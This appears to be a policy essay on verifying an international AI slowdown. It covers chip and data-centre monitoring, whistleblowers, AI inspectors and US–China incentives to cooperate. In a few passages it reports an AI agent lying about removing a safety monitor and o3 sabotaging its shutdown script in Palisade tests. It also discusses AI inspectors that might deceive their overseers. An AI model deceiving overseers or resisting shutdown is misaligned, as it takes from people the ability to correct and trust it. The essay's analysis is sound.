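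*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, argues that human auditors with access to entire laboratories could verify a slowdown with today's methods. They would read the companies' records, question employees and examine the equipment. An unapproved training run would then be about as hard to conceal as an unauthorised take-off from a busy airport. This seems right for a known laboratory, where a large run involves many people and leaves a great deal of data. The argument has little bearing on a laboratory that the auditors don't know exists. Governments would also have to let foreigners see almost everything their leading companies do.

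#### Monitoring built into the chip

The more technical layers are partly meant to avoid that much exposure. The on-chip version begins with secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting without approved software. This software could record each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which model. Inspectors would then check that the certificates accounted for all the chip's time.

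A second feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secret information without showing it to each other. A developer supplies its encrypted model and an inspector supplies encrypted tests. The chip runs a program that both have examined beforehand, then releases only the result, which might be as little as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

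A chip could also help prove its location. It would exchange signed messages with servers around the world, and the time each reply took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The method fails if anyone can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its messages.

Chip security is not yet good enough for a treaty that a powerful state might want to break. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reports that in 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the sale, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips designed by each other's companies.

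#### Monitoring from outside the chip

Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, because both sides can examine them and agree on a simple design. Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips send to one another, and sensors would measure quantities such as power. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of the declared training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results approximately matched. They would also compare the declared work with the total work estimated from the sensor readings.

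These methods are imprecise, and a small error matters at a large site. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the work at a data centre with 100,000 chips, the missing 5 per cent would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Baker and colleagues therefore think these layers suit rules that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. The layers might also require millions of sensors, although using one per rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

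Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs inefficient, so that inspectors have less to interpret. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a user's question sends out only text. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but couldn't easily be combined for a large training run. This would be less drastic than making inference-only chips, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only small changes to existing technology.

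They judged that most of the other technical methods need years of development. In November 2024, they thought developers could probably design and test one device, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and controls what the chip may do, in under two years and then add it to existing chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends further basic development work, including a research consortium, test facilities, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. Governments could already count chips, station inspectors and switch machines off, but they couldn't yet confirm what a rival's chips were doing without exposing the rival's secrets.

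### People who might talk

The three remaining layers are interviews with staff, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and ordinary espionage. They need little preparation, and they can reveal almost any kind of violation, including an undeclared site or tampering with the monitoring devices.

Large projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

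Suppose each of 287 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. With 30 people, it is only 26 per cent. Automated research could therefore make secret work harder to detect. If AI systems do most of the programming, a violator needs a much smaller staff, although it will still need people to run the buildings and direct the work.

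Assuming that people decide independently whether to leak makes detection look more likely than it is. A government that wanted to break a treaty would choose loyal people and watch them, and it could frighten all of them at once. Secrecy didn't keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union later ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty banning them, and other countries learned its full extent only after senior scientists defected.

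Baker and colleagues propose ways to make reporting easier, such as anonymous channels, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations, so that they could report false ones. Interviews might expose even people who don't intend to reveal anything, because a group may struggle to tell a consistent lie when inspectors question its members separately. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

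Espionage doesn't require the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have an interest in exposing the other. This would fail if the two broke the rules together, and it could fail if one found a violation but couldn't prove it without revealing its source.

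Detection methods can support one another. Trying to defeat a technical check will probably involve engineers, who might talk. If three independent methods each have an even chance of catching a violation, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Interviews, whistleblowing and recruiting spies are not really independent, though, because a small and loyal team would weaken all three.

### What an inspection gives away

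States that intend to obey the rules may still refuse to admit inspectors, because the inspectors could learn other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains much of the history of arms control by this conflict between detecting violations and disclosing secrets. It argues that nearly every weapon uses technology with some civilian purpose, so calling a technology "dual-use" doesn't tell us whether states can control it.

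Detection depends partly on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look like commercial ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

The second characteristic is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology is important but isolated, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector at a drone factory might learn how the country makes many other products, including weapons the agreement doesn't cover. Inspections of widely integrated technology are therefore more dangerous to the country that permits them.

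| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of this scheme a "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but can't tolerate what the inspections would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone.

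Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because, according to Vaynman and Volpe, military and civilian rockets were too much alike. By the 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets took off from visible launch centres, and the two governments then reached arms control agreements. Better satellites also helped, and both countries had become more interested in limiting their arsenals, so it is difficult to say how much the change in the rockets mattered.

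The theory's most favourable category contains only two cases, rockets from 1970 and early space technology. Vaynman and Volpe also leave out technologies, such as microprocessors, that are only components of weapons or improve their performance. They note that including these would appear to strengthen their case, since most are widely integrated and have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and no agreements limit them. But states had little reason to limit them. AI often plays this supporting role in weapons, so the historical evidence applies to it only indirectly.

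Still, AI looks like a clear candidate for the dead zone. The same model can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers to repair or attack them, and offices, laboratories and armies all use such models. An agreement that allowed civilian AI but banned military AI would be extremely hard to check.

A limit on AGI research avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to separate civilian from military work. A cap on training compute, for example, applies equally to a hospital's model and an army's. Inspectors do have to distinguish large training runs from other uses of the chips, but researchers can make progress on that technical problem. The cap does much less to solve the disclosure problem, since a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' private data and perhaps military projects. Confidential computing and similar methods are important chiefly because,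 if they worked, an inspector could confirm that a run was legal without learning how the model was made.

Restrictions on research itself would be harder to verify than limits on chips. Two or three people could come up with an idea in an ordinary office, with no unusual heat or power use to detect. To find forbidden research, inspectors would have to read scientists' code and messages and question them about their plans. The original argument about detectability is close to correct here, but researchers generally need experiments to learn whether an idea works, and a large experiment needs chips.

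### Surveillance as a cost

The burden of monitoring depends heavily on how large a cluster must be before the rules apply. If they cover only clusters of many thousands of chips, most of the people affected work for a few very rich companies. The MIRI draft sets the limit for undeclared clusters at 16 chips, so inspectors would also have to deal with universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

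False alarms also increase as the search extends to smaller sites. A method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites would produce perhaps a dozen false suspects worldwide among data centres above 10 MW, and between 100 and 300 among those above 0.1 MW. If investigators extended the search to every business that uses as much electricity as these smaller data centres, there would be tens of thousands. Each would need a closer look, and most of the owners would have done nothing wrong. The search for the smallest sites would therefore be both the most intrusive and the least effective.

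Governments could also use these monitoring systems for other purposes. A register of AI researchers would help a state that wanted to stop its scientists from emigrating, and a system for reporting violations could turn into a system of political informers. This risk is greater because people can cite the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any intrusion.

Chips that block forbidden work might also let whoever issues the permissions shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting foreign inspectors see each permission without being able to refuse it. They would also restrict monitoring to large-scale computing and use confidential methods wherever possible.

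Those protections are sensible, but the first may not last. As algorithms improve, a rule that covers only large clusters will miss more and more dangerous projects, and governments will be tempted to extend it. Baker and colleagues think it probably isn't viable to indefinitely prevent a particular amount of compute or a particular ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for society to prepare defences. The MIRI draft might have to stay in force for decades, whereas this aim is more modest and would need far less surveillance.

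### AI systems as inspectors

In his 2009 paper on arms control, Shulman suggested that AI systems could carry out inspections and report only violations. Unlike a human inspector, who would remember what he had seen, an AI inspector could examine everything in a laboratory, report only whether the laboratory had obeyed the rules, and then be erased. If this worked, states could permit very thorough inspections without giving away their secrets, which would solve the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

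AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors use a company's own AI agents, or trusted ones from outside, to search its data for possible violations. People would then review what the agents found. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI trusted by two rival countries that could evaluate either country's model and reveal only its conclusion. They say this depends on favourable developments in the technology.

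Privacy is a serious objection even if the system reports only what it should. People behave differently when they know something is reading all their messages. A government could also change what counts as a violation. A small change to the software's instructions could make it search for political opposition, and the people it watched might never know. A promise to report only violations is also difficult to keep, because when the system wrongly accuses a laboratory, the laboratory will deny it and human inspectors will have to examine the evidence, including any secrets it contains.

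The two countries would also have to trust the inspector. If American engineers built it, China would suspect it of spying or of ignoring American violations. A joint project would help, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Restricting the inspector to a one-word report would limit how much it could leak but would not stop it from lying. Each country could instead supply its own inspector, with either able to demand a human investigation. That would make it harder to hide a violation but easier for a hostile government to raise false alarms.

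Trust is also harder to justify for more capable systems. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of research, developers could probably make systems like those of 2024 refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this could be extremely difficult for much more advanced systems, because it resembles the general problem of making AI safe. An Astra agent has already lied about removing a safety monitor. If a treaty froze AI at a level where AI inspectors were trustworthy, a secret project that exceeded that level might be able to deceive them.

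Shulman and Armstrong mention a different possibility, in which the first country to gain a decisive advantage from AI uses its systems to enforce safety rules on all the others. The other countries would not need to trust the inspector, because they would have no choice. This might prevent a later catastrophe, but it would not make the race before it any safer. A treaty in the near future could use AI more cautiously, to search records and direct human inspectors to the suspicious ones. This would save a lot of labour, but the human inspectors would still see some of the secrets that Shulman's inspector was supposed to protect.

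## Whether states have reason to cooperate

Inspections can reassure governments that want an agreement, but they can't make a government want one. According to an article on AI arms control in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

Sotala and Yampolskiy report two opposing arguments about whether states would cooperate. Shulman argued in 2009 that AGI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual, and Gubrud argued that automation would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation much harder. Their views overlap, however. Shulman and Armstrong also expected coordination to be harder than it was with nuclear weapons, and Gubrud concluded that countries would have to cooperate anyway. Shulman and Gubrud differ mainly on how far ahead one country could get.

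### Shulman's argument: every state is exposed

In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong argue that a state is in danger as soon as anyone develops an AI capable of starting an intelligence explosion. The state might suffer from an accident, which is the collective-action problem again, or whoever succeeded might dominate it militarily.

The threat of dominance rests on the claim that a lead of months could become a lead of many technological generations, because the leader's research would speed up while its rival's continued at the old pace. If AI makes research k times as fast, a country that reaches this pace m months before its rival does k × m months' worth of ordinary research in that time.

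| Lead | Research twice as fast | 20 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months' progress | 5 years' | 25 years' |
| 6 months | 1 year's | 10 years' | 50 years' |
| 12 months | 2 years' | 20 years' | 100 years' |

In the last column, people do one per cent of the work and machines do the rest in almost no time. The first column is closer to the present. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as before. That speedup would turn a six-month lead into the equivalent of a year's, which is useful but hardly decisive.

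The calculation also treats all progress as research. Armies need tested weapons in large numbers, and better designs don't speed up every factory equally. Shulman and Armstrong add that the result depends on how quickly the leader's technology grows compared with how quickly it spreads to others. A rival that steals the designs doesn't have to repeat the research.

Nuclear weapons might protect a country whose AI is many generations behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why even an early superintelligence could struggle to disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to finish before the victim noticed and responded. Governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack on the missiles by miniature drones would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.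 Experts haven't settled the question. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive capabilities.

If a decisive lead is possible, losing the race could be worse than losing most wars. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country with a monopoly on the intelligence explosion might use it to make its own position permanent, with permanent totalitarianism as one possible result. This gives states a powerful reason to want an agreement, but also a reason to race. Shulman and Armstrong expect states that distrust their rivals, or that want such power for themselves, to push AI research hard and bring the most capable systems under government control.

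The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the danger with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he recalls their consensus that the US government would not prevent the development of advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. They accepted Shulman's premise about the stakes but drew the opposite conclusion.

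### Gubrud's argument: less reason to keep the peace

Most of *Nanotechnology and International Security* is about assemblers, molecular-scale manufacturing machines that could also build copies of themselves. In a shorter section on AI, Gubrud argues that AI alone could lead to much the same problems, because an industry that needs no human workers can in principle reproduce itself too.

Gubrud argued that trade gives countries a reason to avoid war, because they would lose the materials and goods they buy from one another. If automated factories could make almost everything from local materials, countries would trade less and lose a strong common interest in a stable world order. Wage labour would also disappear, which might leave large populations without work and open to demagogues. The same machines would make it practical to extract resources from the oceans, Antarctica and space, where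 ownership is disputed or undefined. Some countries would want to divide these resources fairly, and others would claim whatever they reached first. Gubrud thought the division of these resources was the issue most likely to cause serious hostility, even between democracies and allies.

He expected only some countries to become self-reliant. Those that couldn't develop the technology would depend more than ever on the advanced powers for access to it, and would lose the market for their labour and raw materials. He foresaw a partial return to imperialism, with the major powers competing for client states. A dependent country might badly want an international agreement but would have little to offer in return.

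The claim about trade is the weaker part of his case. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, while the United States and the Soviet Union traded little and still negotiated limits on their missiles. Mike Treder made a similar argument about nanotechnology and trade, and the Center on Long-Term Risk essay replies that countries might still be desperate to trade knowledge to avoid falling behind. The argument also fits AGI less well than it fits assemblers, because an automated car factory still needs copper and lithium, which many countries would have to import.

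Gubrud's military argument is more substantial. Suppose two rivals have equally good assemblers that copy themselves every fifteen minutes, the speed he suggests for a mature system. A country that starts an arms build-up one hour before its rival gets four extra doublings, so for a time it has sixteen times as much equipment. Each side would feel pressure to start first, and then perhaps to attack before the other caught up. Production this fast might remove the caution that Cold War strategists hoped rough equality would create.

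Ordinary factories run by AI would expand much more slowly, as Gubrud acknowledges. If an automated industry took a year to double in size, a month's head start would give its owner an advantage of only about 6 per cent. The danger of a sudden build-up therefore comes mostly from molecular manufacturing. Without it, states would have more time to respond if someone broke an agreement. AI software is an exception, because its owner can copy it as quickly as computers become available to run it.

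#### What Gubrud wanted instead

Gubrud argued that armed rivals couldn't live safely with these technologies, but he thought states could promise not to mass-produce the new weapons or prepare the facilities for doing so. He thought they could verify this by letting treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. As modest first steps, he proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit and attacks on objects in space, rules for dividing the resources of the sea and outer space before anyone could reach them, and further nuclear disarmament.

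He didn't think these controls would last while countries kept threatening one another, because a government in a serious crisis would probably withdraw from a weak agreement. In the long run he wanted something close to a single global security regime, with common laws and cooperative military arrangements. Countries would still set their own local laws, and he was wary of a world government that could become a tyranny.

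This is a much bigger demand than a treaty on AGI research, and Gubrud doesn't really explain how states would come to meet it. He observes that the permanent members of the Security Council failed to disarm radically in the 1990s, when none of them had a quarrel serious enough to cause a war. If they wouldn't cooperate then, it's hard to see why they would when trade was collapsing and new weapons were appearing. His argument shows that states would need to cooperate, but states don't always reach an agreement, even when they all see the need for one.

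### How the size of the lead changes the incentive

Gubrud expected several powers to acquire the new technologies at about the same time, because research was under way worldwide and he thought the cost of a breakthrough would fall steeply over time. The United States would have to spend a great deal to gain a few years, while countries that couldn't afford a crash programme would catch up soon afterwards for much less. A country with an early lead would have only a few years to impose a new world order, and he doubted that democratic leaders would dare to attack a large nuclear power.

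Shulman and Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on a longer gap than this, since a lead of a few months might be enough in an intelligence explosion. The disagreement is therefore more about what a country can do with a lead than about how long the lead is.

Suppose that winning the race to AGI outright is worth 1 to a state, and that losing it or suffering an AI disaster is worth 0. If the chance of disaster is d, and the state has a chance p of winning if there is no disaster, then racing is worth p(1 − d). An agreement that everyone keeps avoids the disaster and preserves the balance of power, an outcome worth b. The state should sign if b is greater than p(1 − d).

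| Chance of winning | Value of racing, no risk of disaster | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Most governments probably fear being dominated more than they would enjoy dominating, so b might be 0.6. Two equally matched states would then both sign, however small the risk of disaster. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning would sign only if the risk exceeded 14 per cent, and one with a 90 per cent chance only if it exceeded 33 per cent. In both cases, the weaker rival would sign at any level of risk.

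If b were only 0.5, two equal states with no fear of an accident would gain nothing by signing. One state's loss in a contest for dominance is the other's gain, so the danger of dominance, Shulman's second, gives states a common interest only if they are averse to gambling with their independence. An accident would threaten all of them, and his argument depends more on that danger than on the danger of dominance.

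Gubrud assumes that no state can win outright, so racing leads to a tense confrontation between armed equals. Every state should prefer an agreement to that, but the agreement is at risk later, when a crisis tempts one of them to break it before the others do. Under Shulman's assumption, cooperation could fail from the start because the leading country may refuse to sign, and any signatory that cheats successfully could win everything.

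An agreement might give the leader better terms than its rival. With a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.72 to the leader and 0.08 to the other state, a total of 0.80. An agreement that prevented the disaster could in principle give the leader 0.8 and its rival 0.2, leaving both better off. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that the powers share the benefits of AI. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a formal study of technology races, finds that a leader can sometimes secure restraint by sharing part of its technology, but only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a leader that is barely in front can't share much without losing its lead, and one that is far ahead has little reason to share.

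Goldstein and Salib (2025) go further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposing that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If they both owned the leading lab, neither would need to fear the other winning. However, each would have to give up the hope of winning alone, and that hope makes the country that is ahead reluctant to cooperate.

The threat of attack by a desperate rival could also make the lead less attractive. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite James Miller's suggestion that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if most of its own population would die as a result. A leading country that took this risk seriously would have another reason to negotiate, or to keep its progress secret.

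### Who depends on whom for chips

Gubrud imagined advanced countries that could make whatever they needed at home. At present, the AI that might make them self-reliant depends on chip suppliers in several countries, and neither the United States nor China could easily replace all of those suppliers on its own. A war over Taiwan would probably cut off both countries' AI developers from TSMC's factories, so both have the kind of shared interest in peace there that Gubrud thought would disappear.

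The dependence is unequal, though. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, lists computing power, chip-making tools, chip designs and trained people among the inputs concentrated in Western and allied hands. By Epoch AI's count, China has about 5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

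The United States could use this dependence to encourage China to sign, by offering chips in return for inspections or by refusing to supply countries outside the treaty, as the MIRI draft proposes. But if it withholds the chips whatever China does, China gains nothing by signing and has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that means between a quarter and a half of the advantage would remain after a decade. Export controls may therefore lead China to the kind of self-reliance that Gubrud feared automated factories would bring, and the chips will become less useful in bargaining every year.

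Trade in other goods continues. The two governments have agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's aim "to de-risk, not to decouple". Gubrud's reason for pessimism therefore doesn't apply yet, though this doesn't refute his prediction, which was about a world that already has advanced AI.

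### How far behind China is

Dodge and Hochberg write that China trails in foundation models (large general-purpose models) and in the hardware to run them. Their account of DeepSeek suggests that a lead over China is hard to turn into a lasting advantage. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was good enough for many tasks and reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Nvidia's market value fell by about $589 billion in one day. Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the outputs of Western models, in breach of those models' terms.

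If they are right, followers are behaving as Gubrud expected, arriving soon after the leader and spending much less. But the method works only while the leader sells access to its best systems. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A government that expected an intelligence explosion would probably restrict access to its models much more tightly, and copying them would then require spies. Present conditions look more like Gubrud's scenario, but a secret national project could move them towards Shulman's.

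American leaders evidently believe they are ahead. By the calculation above, this makes the United States the harder country to persuade, unless its leaders think the risk of an accident is large.

### What the two governments say they want

Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted by Rediff. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization and a plan for global AI governance.

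Bessent described the American aims nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. He wanted the governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, alert each other to serious incidents and keep human judgement in command. He also said the governments should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

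The official U.S. and Chinese statements from September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each promises an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "SI", for superintelligence, while the Chinese text calls it "AI". According to Bessent, the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that they did so while competing for supremacy in the technology.

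None of these statements offers to limit AGI research. Their commitments require little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of what either government would give up. But they do show that both governments publicly acknowledge shared dangers, which is the starting point of Shulman's argument. George Chen, a consultant interviewed about the summit in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade, rather than with the contentious issues of AI and chip controls.

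### Whether China would comply

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, so it would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They say China has long accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and they compare it to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union. They put the chance that a treaty would limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

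Because the two legal systems differ, a Chinese employee who reported a secret training run would be taking a much greater risk than an American, who could go to a journalist or a court. China's recent conduct doesn't inspire confidence either. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, succeeding against roughly four. Li had presented China's plan for AI governance less than four months earlier. But states spy on one another while keeping arms treaties, so the campaign is better evidence of China's intentions in general than of how it would treat a particular agreement.

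The historical cases are less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. As they acknowledge, other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so the failure was in enforcement. The victors had also imposed the treaty on Germany, which had little reason to want it to work. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) judges the whole system for controlling nuclear weapons imperfect but remarkably successful, because few countries acquired the bomb and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That system included deterrence, alliances and export controls as well as treaties, so its success can't be credited to treaties alone.

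Ted Greenwood's 1986 study of nuclear arms control, which the Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes, found no case in which an agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to build. The only Soviet innovation that agreements had possibly restrained was putting more warheads on existing missiles. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a treaty will stop AGI research, which both governments want very much. But it also weakens the fear that treaties constrain the United States while the other side cheats, since on Greenwood's evidence they had hardly constrained the United States at all.

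#### The reply from shared danger and detection

The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that their second reason depends on their first, which in turn depends on China not getting caught. A freeze that both countries obeyed would keep China behind, so China gains from a slowdown only if it continues its research in secret.

Dodge and Hochberg say that meaningful verification is impossible because the same model can produce a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. This is a good argument against a treaty that bans harmful uses, but a much weaker one against a limit on large training runs.

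Their own policy also relies on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to control physical hardware, cloud access, and chips that companies have already sold. If officials could do this well enough to keep chips out of China, their records would help inspectors estimate how many chips China has. Dodge and Hochberg reply that current controls are often evaded. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Yet they think proper enforcement could make the controls last for nearly ten years.

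This is not a complete contradiction. Export controls can be useful even if they only slow China down, and they don't require its permission, whereas treaty inspectors would need to enter Chinese data centres and catch fairly small violations. But the two approaches can support each other. The United States could keep its export controls while a treaty was in force, so that a violator would have fewer chips to use. China would probably demand that the United States relax the controls in return for signing, and negotiators would have to decide how much of that protection to give up.

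The other part of the reply is that China's leaders don't want to lose control of AI either. Dodge and Hochberg judge Chinese interests almost entirely by whether Beijing gains on Washington. Yet they describe tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to stop such systems from spreading to adversaries. But a more capable system with the same tendency would be just as dangerous in an American laboratory, and their advice to go "as quickly as possible" would leave less time to correct the tendency.

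The strength of the reply depends on the risk of an accident. If the risk is small, AI is mostly a contest for power, and a government told to hold back will suspect that its rival wants to win. Dodge and Hochberg's distrust is then reasonable. If the risk is large, China would have a reason to comply even if it were dishonest, as long as its leaders believed in the danger and could see the United States complying too.

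They also object to offering countries technology in return for restraint. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, countries received nuclear materials and training for peaceful purposes, but some used them in weapons programmes. An American negotiator who offered China advanced chips or a share in a joint laboratory would take the same risk. Renting out computing time in monitored data centres would be safer than handing over hardware, because the supplier could cut off access.

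Dodge and Hochberg almost take American compliance for granted, but China has reason to doubt it. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, the second time after accusing Russia of violating it. Both withdrawals were lawful, but that would do little to reassure China if it had already shut down its own projects. Chinese officials would also have read promises to win the race in American strategy papers. China would therefore want an agreement that let it resume work as quickly as the United States could, and the United States would want the same protection against China.

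## Whether an agreement could come in time

Even if the United States and China trusted each other enough to sign an agreement, they would have to do so before anyone built a dangerous AGI. Goertzel and Pitt thought this very unlikely. Their argument depends on what they call an AGI Sputnik moment, a technological achievement that shows the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. The name refers to the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, which convinced Americans that spaceflight was real and that they were behind.

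Before such a moment, they argue, a government has little reason to restrict AGI, because the danger is speculative and distant while the early technology is already making money and improving people's lives. After the moment, the value of AGI is obvious, so even if some countries ban it, others will eagerly continue. Diplomats have struggled to agree even on threats as plain as nuclear weapons and pollution. While they negotiate over AGI, the breakthrough will already be underway, and the countries still developing the technology will gain a growing advantage over those that stopped.

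Goertzel and Pitt allow for one exception, in which severe technical bottlenecks remain after the Sputnik moment and full human-level AGI is further off than it seems. Governments would then be alarmed but still have time, perhaps enough to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

The argument depends on how long AGI takes to arrive after the moment and how long governments take to reach a working agreement. Goertzel and Pitt don't estimate either, but there is plenty of historical evidence on how long agreements take.

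### How long past agreements took

The last column applies each treaty's pace to a proposal that a government makes in January 2027.

| Agreement | First proposal | Open for signature | In force | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | – | – |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.5 years | 2036 |
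| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 years | 2038 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 years | About 2056 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5.7 years | 2032 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. For chemical weapons, the table counts from 1968, when the disarmament committee in Geneva took up the subject. Counting from 1984, when the United States presented a full draft, would cut the time to 13 years.

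The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States presented it to the United Nations only ten months after Hiroshima. The bombing was a far more convincing demonstration of danger than anything AI has produced. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The two sides were deadlocked by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The plan would have required the country that was behind to stop while its rival still had the weapon, and China could make a similar complaint about a freeze on AI.

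*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American defence think tank CNAS, examines why some arms agreements succeed. States are most reluctant to give up weapons with high military value. If they do want an agreement, it is more feasible when few countries have to join, when the limits are simple, when each side can check that the other is complying, and when there is an earlier agreement to build on.

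These conditions explain much of the variation in the table. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only three ratifications, from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and came into force two months after they signed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 and took twenty months. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took more than four years.

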